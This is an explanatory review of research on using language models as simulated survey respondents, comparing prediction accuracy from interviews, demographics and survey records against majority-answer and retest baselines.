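# Predicting individual people's answers with language models from interview transcripts: accuracy on held-out choices and the value of extra context

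## The task, the baselines and the scores

A large language model, a program trained on text to produce more of it, can fill in a questionnaire in place of a particular person. A researcher interviews someone, puts the transcript into the prompt and asks the model to answer new questions as that person would. The person answers the same questions separately, and the researcher compares the two sets of answers. Some versions use answers from an earlier survey instead of an interview. Companies already sell such predictions for market research, and social scientists hope to test questions and experiments this way before paying human participants. Researchers call the prompted model an "agent" or a "digital twin"; a plainer name is "simulated respondent".

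*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical procedure. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Their prompt begins by telling the model to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would", then gives the interview transcript and up to four survey questions with their answer options. The model returns one option per question, word for word, and a script checks it against the option the participant chose. The participant's choice is called a held-out answer because the researchers keep it out of the prompt and use it to score the prediction.

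A transcript can reveal an answer that was held out for testing. The interview script in that study included a question about whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The General Social Survey, the long-running American survey that supplied many of the test questions, has a question with almost the same wording, so a model could copy the answer from the transcript. Such overlap between input and test is called leakage, and careful researchers remove the affected questions before scoring.

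### Populations and individuals

The field began with the easier aim of reproducing the patterns in whole groups' answers. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographic records of real survey participants into short first-person backstories, had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer as each participant, and compared this "silicon sample" with the human one. They wrote that success at matching group patterns "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

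A simulation of a population only has to get the distribution of answers right. If 60 of 100 people favour a policy, a simulation in which any 60 favour it is perfect by that standard, even though it could be wrong about 80 of the 100 individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference between predicting populations and predicting individuals with a thought experiment in which the predictions for a question are shuffled among the participants. The average and spread do not change, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person.

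Several projects have used language models to predict individual people's answers. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Kim and Lee trained a language model on successive waves of the General Social Survey and had it fill in answers that individual respondents had not given. It did this well, but less well for questions the survey had never asked. Park and colleagues put interviews into the prompt. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) supplied a public dataset of about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions to support such predictions. But Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply simulated answers and found that only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. Another 11 checked averages and distributions, and 35 checked nothing beyond averages.

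Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, see a practical advantage in predicting individuals, because researchers can combine the predictions into any group they define but can't split a simulated "typical pensioner" into actual pensioners. The combined predictions can still misrepresent the group. A model that gives everyone the most common answer will often be right about individuals, but it will show no disagreement among them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an example in which 30 people answered a question about dislike of change. Eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4, for an average of 2.07. One model answered 2 in 552 of its 560 draws, so its average was nearly perfect even though it barely distinguished between people.

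### What goes into the prompt

The most limited input contains no information about the person. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, gave a model only the questions and asked how an ordinary respondent would answer them.

The next baseline gives the model only demographics. Park and colleagues use five attributes (ideology, party, race, gender and age), written in the manner of Argyle and colleagues: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses fourteen, including household size and religious attendance, so "demographics only" does not mean the same thing in every paper. A self-written description gives the model a little more information. Participants introduce themselves in a short paragraph, as they might to a stranger.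 One 20-year-old New Yorker mentions a working middle-class family, a love of sport and travel, and kind friends.

Much of the research compares how accurately a person's answers can be predicted from different parts of an interview. The core answers are the person's replies to the opening set of questions, without any follow-ups. Su and colleagues used ten opening questions, each on a different psychological domain. Their interviewer, itself a language model, then asked three to five adaptive follow-ups, which it composed in response to what the person had just said. The full transcript consists of the core answers, the adaptive follow-ups and the replies to them. If predictions from the full transcript are more accurate than predictions from the core answers, the reason may simply be that the person said more. Su and colleagues therefore also asked some participants fixed follow-ups, which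 were worded identically for everyone. A summary of the interview can also be used in place of the transcript.

A survey record is a person's answers to many earlier closed questions. The records in Peng and colleagues' prompts were about 128,000 characters each and covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and more. Such a record spans hundreds of topics but, unlike an interview, gives only the chosen answers and not the person's reasons. Some studies supply both a transcript and a record.

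### Baselines

An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without the score of a predictor that has no information about the person. The lowest baseline is random guessing, which gets 35% right on the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues scored.

The no-information baseline is the same model's score when the prompt contains nothing about the person. Subtracting it from the model's full score shows how much the personal data contributed. The majority-answer baseline uses no language model and predicts the most common answer for everyone. Su and colleagues exclude each participant's own answer when calculating the majority answer for that participant, so that it can't influence the prediction. On the 150 survey questions, predicting the sample's most common answer scores 59.3%. For numerical scales, the equivalent baseline predicts the item mean, which is the average human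 answer to a question, for everyone.

The majority answer is arguably an unfair baseline, because it uses other people's answers to the question being tested. The model does not get those answers, and nobody has them when the question is new. Park and colleagues partly address this by taking the most common answers from the public 2022 wave of the survey instead, which scores 56.3% on the questions that appear in both that wave and their study. A model that scores below the majority answer may still be useful where no majority is on record, but its score does not support the usual claim that it has learned something about the individual from the interview.

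The other end of the scale is retest agreement (R), the share of their earlier answers that people repeat when asked the same questions again. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks.

### Ten people and three questions

Suppose ten people rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "Most people can be trusted", "The government should spend more on railways", and "I would move to another town for a better job". Each cell below gives the person's answer, followed by a prediction based on their interviews.

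| Person | Trust | Railways | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, guess 4 | 4, guess 4 | 3, guess 4 |
| Ben | 4, guess 4 | 4, guess 4 | 3, guess 3 |
| Carla | 4, guess 4 | 4, guess 2 | 3, guess 3 |
| Dev | 4, guess 4 | 2, guess 4 | 5, guess 4 |
| Eva | 4, guess 4 | 2, guess 4 | 5, guess 5 |
| Finn | 4, guess 4 | 2, guess 2 | 3, guess 3 |
| Gita | 4, guess 2 | 2, guess 2 | 3, guess 3 |
| Hugo | 2, guess 2 | 2, guess 2 | 3, guess 3 |
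| Ida | 2, guess 2 | 2, guess 2 | 3, guess 3 |
| Jon | 2, guess 4 | 2, guess 2 | 1, guess 2 |

On each statement, seven of the ten people give the same answer, so the majority-answer baseline predicts 4, 2 and 3 for everyone. Suppose also that the ten people are asked again two weeks later and repeat 24 of their 30 answers, so R is 80%. In the formulas, A is the predictor's exact-match accuracy and B is the accuracy of the baseline, which here is the majority answer.

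| Score | Formula | Majority answer | Interview reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy, A | identical answers ÷ all answers | 21/30 = 70% | 22/30 = 73.3% |
| Mean absolute error | average distance between prediction and answer | 18/30 = 0.60 | 13/30 = 0.43 |
| Closeness | 1 − mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Correlation across people | covariance of predictions and answers ÷ product of their standard deviations, for one question | no value | 0.52, 0.36, 0.88 |
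| Normalised accuracy | A/R | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Share of the distance covered | (A − B)/(R − B) | 0% | 33% |

The two predictors score almost the same in the first three rows. Closeness is the most lenient of these measures because a wrong answer still earns most of the credit if it is close to the right one. For example, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. In the 19 studies of Peng and colleagues, answers drawn at random score 0.629 on this measure, and the no-information baseline scores 0.734. Papers often call closeness "accuracy", as Peng and colleagues and Kinzinger and Hartmann do, so two published accuracies may not be comparable.

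Correlation across people does separate the predictors. It measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also received higher predictions. The majority answer is the same for everyone, so its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined; Peng and colleagues enter such cases as 0. The interview reader averages 0.65 over the three questions. (The usual method converts each correlation to Fisher's z, a scale suited to averaging, and converts the mean back.) Exact matching can hide differences between predictors. On the railway question, the interview reader and the majority answer both have seven of ten answers right and a mean error of 0.60. But the interview reader correctly identified two of the three people who want more spending, while the majority answer missed all three.

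The correlation is computed across people within one question. Some papers instead compute it across questions for one person, but that correlation can be high even if the predictor uses no information about the person, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some statements than to others. For example, Finn's answers are 4, 2 and 3, and the majority predictions are also 4, 2 and 3, so the correlation is 1.

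A predictor can achieve a high correlation by ranking people well and still get everyone's answer wrong, so a study needs to report an error or an accuracy beside the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

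Normalised accuracy has done the most to build the reputation of simulated respondents, but it should be treated with caution because a predictor can score well without distinguishing between people. In the example, a predictor that gave all ten people the same answers was "87.5% as accurate as the people themselves". The same problem occurs with real data. When Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the accuracy evaluation of Twin-2K-500, predicting the item mean reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the simulated respondents reached 89.0%. (Ahn and colleagues use "normalized accuracy" to mean the closeness score in the third row.) Park and colleagues also note that dividing by R is impossible for mean absolute error when a participant repeats every answer, because the retest error is zero.

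The share of the distance covered is measured from the baseline, so predicting the majority answer scores zero. The formula also works for errors. If each of the six changed answers moved by one point, the retest error is 0.20, and the interview reader covers (0.43 − 0.60)/(0.20 − 0.60), or 42%. However, the share depends on the choice of B, which varies between papers. Park and colleagues, for instance, measure some of their gains from the demographic prediction. The share is also unstable when B and R are close. In the example, one more correct answer would double it from 33% to 67%.

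All of these scores require a single answer from the model. If the model instead assigns a probability to every option, its forecast can be scored with a proper scoring rule, under which the true probabilities earn the best score on average. *Probable but Not Valid* compares such forecasts with a baseline that uses the share of other respondents who chose each answer as that answer's probability. This is the probabilistic version of the majority-answer baseline.

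### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A predictor can score higher than R, because retest agreement compares two answers that can both vary, while a prediction can stay fixed. Suppose people say yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8/0.68, or 118%.

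A predictor's correlation with people's answers can also exceed the retest correlation of those answers. In classical test theory, an observed score correlates with the underlying true score at the square root of the test's reliability, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) sets out in a study of image ratings. If the reliability is a retest correlation of 0.64, perfect predictions of people's settled views would correlate with their answers at 0.80. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue that a model's performance can likewise exceed the agreement between people who label data.

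R also depends on when the second survey takes place. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability because some people change their minds between surveys. A longer gap tends to lower R, which makes the same predictions look better when their accuracy is divided by it. After two weeks, the participants of Park and colleagues were more consistent than the published reliability estimates on 108 of 131 survey questions, but those estimates come from panels with two years between waves. Memory could raise R, since people who recall their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Park and colleagues call their retest a benchmark, which seems the right word, because it gives a sense of how steady the answers are and a predictor can exceed it.

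### Comparing two inputs

If one study reports 72% accuracy with long interviews and another reports 68% with short ones, the gap could come from interview length, but it could equally come from easier questions or from participants with more conventional views. To isolate the effect of length, researchers can predict the same people's answers to the same questions twice, once from a long interview and once from a short one, and analyze the difference between each person's two scores.

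*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models on the same test, which also applies to comparing two inputs to one model. If a and b are each person's average scores under the two inputs, the variance of the mean difference across n people is (Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b))/n. With a separate group of n people for each input, the covariance term would drop out. People who are easy to predict from one input are mostly easy to predict from the other, so the covariance is usually positive and the paired comparison is more precise. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

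In the invented example, the interview reader gets one more answer right than the majority answer does for each of Ben, Hugo and Ida, one fewer for each of Dev and Gita, and the same number for the other five. The mean difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.8. With two separate groups of ten people, the standard error would be 10.2. The paired interval runs from about −12 to +19 points, which is too narrow because the factor 1.96 assumes a larger sample.

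The calculation goes person by person because one person's answers are correlated. Treating 30 answers from ten people as 30 independent observations can make a result look far more certain than it is. In reading tests where several questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Su and colleagues therefore run their main comparisons on participants' averages and report an interval for each difference. The model also adds noise because it may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

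The interval matters most when a study reports that extra material made no difference. An interval from −12 to +19 points is compatible with a large gain, a large loss or no effect. An interval from −2 to +2 would rule out any gain likely to justify another hour of a participant's time.

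## Comparing inputs: two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues predicted the same people's answers from five inputs, which allows the paired comparison just described. The first version of their study, in 2024, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the interviews, predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and corrected several errors, so the current figures differ. The study's title has also changed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites it under an older one, "LLM agents grounded in self-reports enable general-purpose simulation of individuals".

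### The interviews and the five inputs

A recruitment firm recruited participants from an online panel to fill quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample resembles the adult population on most of these, but only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school (the target was 10.6%), and 35% were Democrats (the target was 27%). By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first wave in the summer of 2024 and 1,052 returned for the second. The main analysis covers only those 1,052. Predictions were about four points less accurate for the people who dropped out, but interviews and survey records together improved on demographics by nearly as much for them (11.8 points) as for those who returned (12.4 points).

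A program conducted the interviews by voice, using a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans at length about their lives. Park and colleagues wanted a script written by other researchers so that its content would not favour their test questions. The script starts with the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, work, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money. Each of the 99 scripted questions had a time limit, from a few seconds to about ten minutes. Within that limit, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move to the next question. If a participant mentioned enjoying nature while growing up in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails, but if they answered a question about occupation with "I am a dentist", it would move on. The average interview contained 82 follow-ups and about 6,500 words from the participant.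 In a pilot with 35 interviews, ten of them by human interviewers, transcripts of the program's interviews predicted survey answers as well as transcripts of the human-led ones, although a pilot this small could easily miss a modest difference.

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

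The most limited inputs are the five demographic attributes and the short self-description. The others are the survey record (the person's other answers to the General Social Survey and the personality questionnaire), the full transcript, and the transcript and record together. For survey questions, the researchers removed only the questions they were asking from the record, so closely related questions stayed in. For instance, when Claude predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, the record still includes that person's view of sex between teenagers. For a personality trait, the researchers removed every question about that trait.

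Claude Opus 5.5 answered with a short prompt and a medium amount of reasoning. In a trial with 64 participants, maximum reasoning cost 3.8 times as much and was no more accurate. The researchers had preregistered (publicly filed in advance) a plan to compare interviews with demographics, self-descriptions and random guessing. That plan did not include the survey record or the combined input.

### Survey answers

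The table gives the accuracy on the 150 scored survey questions, with two scores calculated from it.

| Input | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance from majority answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, no model | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey record | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
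| Interview and survey record | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants' retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give very different estimates of what the interview contributes, and normalised accuracy greatly understates it because giving everyone the majority answer scores 75%. By this measure, a prompt with five demographic facts is 76% as accurate as the person, and two hours of conversation add a further 11 points. Measured from the majority answer, the demographic prompt covers a twentieth of the distance to the retest and the interview covers half.

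The 2024 headline changes in the same way. The current revision puts GPT-4o's accuracy with the interviews at 65.6%, which is 83% of retest agreement but only 31% of the distance from the majority answer. (The normalised column above divides one average by another. Park and colleagues divide each person's accuracy by that person's own retest agreement and then average, which changes the results by a point at most.)

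The result is much the same when the baseline comes from the public 2022 survey. On the 132 questions available for that comparison, the baseline scores 56.3%, the interview 68.2%, the combined input 71.8% and the retest 78.8%. The interview closes 53% of the gap between the baseline and the retest, and the combined input closes 69%.

The interview and the survey record predict people's answers about equally well, and adding the record to the interview raises accuracy by 3.3 points. That gain shrank to 2.2 points when the researchers scored the same predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, and the interview alone then beat the record alone by 0.85 points (95% interval 0.57 to 1.13). A likely reason is that people filled in the record and the held-out answers in the same questionnaire, so the record also reflects how they happened to be answering that day.

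The interview's advantage also varies a great deal by subject, as these accuracies show:

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Survey record | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting (67) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness (18) | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
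| Facts and behaviours (35) | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

About two-thirds of the interview's gain over demographics comes from the 53 questions about facts and self-descriptions. On the 97 attitude questions the gain averages less than five points, perhaps because the demographic prompt already includes the person's ideology and party. A life-story interview therefore helps less with predicting opinions than it does overall, and a survey record predicts them slightly better.

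Personal data also made accuracy more even across political groups, at least when it included the survey record. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographics alone and 5.2 points with the combined input. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. With the interview alone, the accuracy gap was 6.9 points, not clearly smaller than with demographics alone.

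### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire scores each person from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues report a correlation between predicted and actual scores of 0.73 with demographics, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with the combined input, compared with 0.95 for the retest. These correlations are calculated across each person's five traits, so they can be high even when the predictions use no information about that person. When calculated across people instead, the correlation averages 0.56 with the interview and 0.86 for the retest.

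The preregistered normalised score is even more misleading, because it makes the predictions look as good as people's own retest answers. It divides each person's correlation by that person's retest correlation, and its average for the combined input is 1.00. The mean absolute errors in the next table show that the predictions are less accurate than the retest answers.

| Input | Personality, error on a 1–5 scale | Games, error on a 0–1 scale | Games, correlation across people |
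|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average for everyone | 0.65 | 0.28 | no value |
| Self-description | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Demographics | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Survey record | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey record | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Participants' retest | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

On personality, the combined input closes about half of the gap between predicting the sample average and using the person's own retest. The survey record closes 44% of it, the interview 24%, and demographics almost none. The interview and the record are about equally good at identifying which of a person's traits are high and which are low, but predictions from the interview exaggerate the differences between traits and misjudge the person's overall level. The record includes the person's ratings on the other four traits, which probably helps the model estimate how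 high or low that person tends to mark the scale.

The games measure generosity, trust and cooperation. In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 with a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends some of $3 to another, the researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which count as two of the five games. In the public goods game, four people each choose how much of $4 to put into a pot, which the researchers double and split evenly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the other earns $8.

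Richer input did not reduce the error in the games. With every input, the predictions were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone, and the differences between inputs were not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The preregistered hypothesis that interviews would give the most accurate predictions held for the survey and for personality, but not for the games. The correlations across people show that the interview contains a little information about who gives more, but not enough to reduce the error.

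These games are hard to predict partly because people play them inconsistently. A subset of 200 participants repeated only 53% of their choices after two weeks. Claude also has strong default answers. With no information about the person, it sent half of the money in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game, and it stayed close to those amounts whatever the input. Participants sent 68% and contributed 74% on average. Personal data changed the predictions substantially only in the prisoner's dilemma. Given demographics, Claude predicted that 98% of people would cooperate, and given the survey record, the interview or both, it predicted between 68% and 75%. In fact, 64% cooperated.

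Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose that the input also include some hypothetical decisions about dividing money. A simpler explanation is that the interview script has no questions resembling the games, and the transcripts rarely offer a basis for inferring how someone would play. Adding the hypothetical decisions would address either problem equally well.

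### Models trained on other people's answers

A researcher who can ask some other people the new question can train a statistical model on their answers instead of prompting a language model. Park and colleagues did this for each survey question, using other participants' answers to train gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision rules. The trees used the survey record and demographics but no interview. They scored 72.6%, practically the same as Claude with the combined input.

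The trees needed about 840 people's answers to each target question to reach that score. With 25 people's answers they scored 57.6%, worse than predicting the majority answer, and with 200 they scored 69.8%, about the same as Claude with a two-hour interview. A company with one question could therefore do as well by asking 200 people and predicting everyone else's answers from a survey record it already has. Interviews make more sense when there will be many new questions that nobody has answered yet. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and Claude's 244 predictions about that person from the transcript cost 72 cents at list prices.

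The interview's value also depends on using a model that can read it. When the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content and trained the trees on those numbers, accuracy was 61.6%, no better than with five demographic attributes. Claude, which read the same transcripts directly, scored 69.4%.

Fine-tuning combines the two approaches. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with publicly available weights, on other participants' interviews, records and answers, then tested it on people it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study and 79% of the way from the majority-answer accuracy to the retest accuracy. A model trained the same way but with only demographics as input reached 62.2%. Other people's answers to the target questions are therefore useful mainly when combined with detailed information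 about the person.

### The person or a generic respondent

To find out whether Claude was giving nearly everyone a stock answer, Park and colleagues ran the prompt with no personal information for 200 participants. On 83% of the questions, all 200 runs gave the same answer. The researchers then counted how often each simulated respondent's answers matched these generic answers and how often they matched the actual person's.

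Predictions from demographics agreed with the generic respondent 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With the combined input, agreement was 64% with the generic respondent and 73% with the person. Predictions from the interview alone were about four points closer to the person than to the generic respondent. The researchers report that Peng and colleagues' simulated respondents, which were built from survey records, had stayed closer to the generic answers.

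The generic respondent's answer is often the person's answer too, so the model can agree with it and still be right. The cases where the model gave a different answer are more informative. In these cases, the model's answer matched the person's 67% of the time with the combined input and 62% with the interview. The generic answer would have been right in at most a quarter of those cases. With demographics, 49% of the answers that differed from the generic one were right.

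A stricter test replaces the generic respondent with the model's prediction for someone of the same age, gender, race, ideology and party. Predictions from the combined input passed, matching the person's answers 73% of the time and the demographic prediction 69% of the time. Predictions from the interview alone narrowly failed, matching the person's answers 69% of the time and the demographic prediction 72% of the time.

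Better individual predictions also made the simulated sample more realistic, though it remained distorted. With demographics as input, answers to survey questions had only 70% of the real spread, and their average correlation with ideology was 0.57 instead of 0.26, which made Americans look far more ideologically consistent than they are. The combined input improved these figures to 87% and 0.38. Across eight such measures, it removed a median of 53.5% of the distortion, but it did not reduce the simulated respondents' tendency to choose the more profitable option in the games more often than people do. The simulated respondents also exaggerated the effects in the psychology experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with the combined input. A researcher who planned four of these experiments from the interview-based predictions would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition,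 but the real effects require 21 to 145. The public 2022 survey matched the distribution of participants' answers to an old question more closely than any of the simulations did.

### Leakage

A language model may have seen its test data during training. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for research with such models, requires that there be no such overlap when researchers use them in prediction studies. If the texts in a researcher's sample are especially likely to have been in the training data, and the model does well on such texts, its measured performance will overstate its true performance.

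This seems a minor threat for the interview study. The participants' transcripts have never been public, so Claude is unlikely to have been trained on them. It was probably trained on a good deal of text about the General Social Survey, which is decades old and widely discussed, so it can roughly predict the typical answers. But it can do that with every input, including demographics, so this can't easily explain why the interview does nine points better.

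The more serious possibility is that the interview included some of the test questions. Park and colleagues paired every survey question with every interview question and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the two questions in each of the 54,694 pairs asked for the same information. They confirmed 24 overlapping survey questions by hand and found two more among the pairs the model was unsure about. A human coder then checked 500 pairs, including all those the model had flagged and extra examples of the doubtful ones, and found one more. The researchers removed all 27 questions, most of them about demographic facts such as education, marital status and religion. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the interview-based predictions from 72.4% to 69.4%.

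This check deals with repeated questions, but people can also reveal an answer when replying to a different question. For example, someone asked about their health may say they are too ill to work, which answers a survey question about employment. Even after the removal, the transcripts contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the claim. Finding answers in the transcript is what the model should do if the aim is to fill in a questionnaire from an interview, but it is poor evidence that the model can anticipate views the person never expressed. When the transcript neither states nor clearly implies the answer, the model still scores about 5 points higher with the interview than with demographics, so direct lookup accounts for only part of the interview's advantage.

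The survey record has a similar problem. The same screening found no duplicates within the General Social Survey, but when the researchers later had Claude search the record for the answers, it found 5.5% of them. Nearly all came from closely linked questions, such as those about citizenship, the 2016 vote and the person's spouse.

### From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5

So far, better models have made personal data neither more nor less valuable. In a rerun of the study, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with every input, by 3.5 to 4.5 points on the survey, but the interview's lead over demographics barely changed, from 9.4 points to 9.0. In a separate comparison on 50 participants, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 70% with the interviews, ten points below the retest. The matching scores from two companies' models hint that the transcripts may now be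 limiting accuracy, but 50 people and two models are too few to be sure.

Claude, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4o in some respects. Given only demographics, GPT-4o produced survey answers with 94% of the real spread, while Claude's had 70%. Given the interviews, Claude also exaggerated the experimental effects more, by a median factor of 5.2 compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o.

The revision also lists errors in the earlier analysis. A mistake in a formula had inflated one experimental effect about 23-fold, and correcting it lowered the correlation between GPT-4o's effects and the participants' effects from 0.98 to 0.68. When calculating correlations, the earlier analysis had also scored many survey answers against the options of the wrong question and replaced unreadable predictions with the participant's own answers. Correcting this reduced the interview's correlation on the survey from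 0.74 to 0.61. Park and colleagues write that the corrections "did not materially change our results". That is fair for the accuracy figures, but the lower correlation for experiments matters to anyone who planned to test experiments this way because of the original figure.

Several of the authors have a financial interest in the results. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein cofounded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst cofounded Prior Foundry, which runs simulations of populations. The authors disclose these interests and state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards. The preregistration gives some protection against bias in the comparison between interviews and demographics, but not in the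 results for the combined input or the distortion measures, which supply the most favourable figures in the current abstract. The code is public, but the transcripts are not, so outsiders can't freely repeat the predictions.

### The contribution of the follow-ups

All participants spoke to an interviewer that adapted its questions, and Claude always received the follow-ups together with the core answers. No group had a scripted interview without follow-ups, or one with fixed follow-ups. The study therefore can't show whether the 82 follow-ups in an average interview improved the predictions.

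Much of the transcript material appears to have been unnecessary. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on the survey by only 2.3 points, and replacing the transcript with a summary lowered it by less than one point. But random deletion removes both scripted questions and follow-ups, so isolating the effect of the follow-ups requires comparing the core answers with the full transcript.

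## Core answers, full transcripts and follow-ups compared on the same people

Su and colleagues compared core answers with full transcripts from the same people, which the study of 1,052 Americans could not do. For 46 people, their model predicted 39.5% of answers correctly from the core answers, 40.0% from the full transcript, and 39.2% with no information about the person.

### The interview and the dilemmas

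The study had 46 participants in two cohorts, 20 in the first and 26 in the second. Thirty-six were between 20 and 30 years old, 28 were women, and about half lived in North America and half in China. The first cohort volunteered through online academic networks and received no pay.

A language model interviewed each participant for about an hour, and participants typed their replies. The ten core questions covered everyday priorities, decision-making, fears, blind spots, stress, relationships, compromises between values, identity, emotions, and the person's life story. The researchers told the model to ask for concrete stories and avoid yes-or-no questions. The model reworded the questions for each participant, but 99% matched the intended subject in an automated comparison of meaning.

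After the person had given all ten core answers, the model picked out three to five points that seemed unclear or especially characteristic and asked a follow-up about each, often referring to the person's own words ("You mentioned X ... could you tell me more about Y?"). This was far less adaptive questioning than in the American study, where interviews averaged 82 follow-ups.

Participants then answered 25 questions about situations in which values conflict. One asks what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and another asks what to do with a suspect when there isn't enough evidence. Others involve dividing money or choosing a group activity. Seventeen questions offer a choice between courses of action, seven use a rating scale, and one asks for a ranking. Few questions ask about facts a participant might have mentioned in the interview, so the model mostly had to infer how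 the person would weigh one value against another.

The second cohort also answered four fixed follow-up questions after the dilemmas. Both cohorts completed a Big Five questionnaire and reported their type on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that sorts people into 16 personality types.

### The inputs and the planned comparisons

OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted each person's answers from several inputs:

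- the core answers alone
- the full transcript, with the adaptive follow-ups
- the core answers with the fixed follow-ups (second cohort only)
- a summary of the personality that emerged from the full interview, written by a language model

GPT-5 also supplied the no-information baseline. The researchers scored choices and ratings by exact match. For the ranking question, they gave credit for each pair of items predicted in the right order.

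Su and colleagues specified five comparisons in advance. The primary one was between adaptive and fixed follow-ups in the second cohort. Others compared the core answers with no information, and the full transcript with the core answers. The model quoted the passage it had relied on for each prediction, and another comparison, limited to predictions from full transcripts, tested whether the model was right more often when it quoted a follow-up.

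### Accuracy on the dilemmas

| Input | All 46 people | First cohort (20) | Second cohort (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, no model | 40.7% | 35.8% | 42.6% |
| No information | 39.2% | 42.7% | 36.5% |
| Core answers | 39.5% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Core answers and fixed follow-ups | not asked | not asked | 39.4% |
| Full transcript | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.2% |
| Summary | 38.8% | 39.3% | 38.5% |

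None of the interview-based inputs beat the majority answer overall. The paired differences between inputs were small:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript minus core answers, everyone | +0.5 | −1.7 to +2.7 |
| Full transcript minus no information, everyone | +0.8 | −2.4 to +4.1 |
| Full transcript minus summary, everyone | +1.2 | −1.7 to +4.0 |
| Full transcript minus core answers, second cohort | +1.1 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
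| Core answers with fixed follow-ups minus core answers alone, second cohort | +0.3 | −2.2 to +2.9 |

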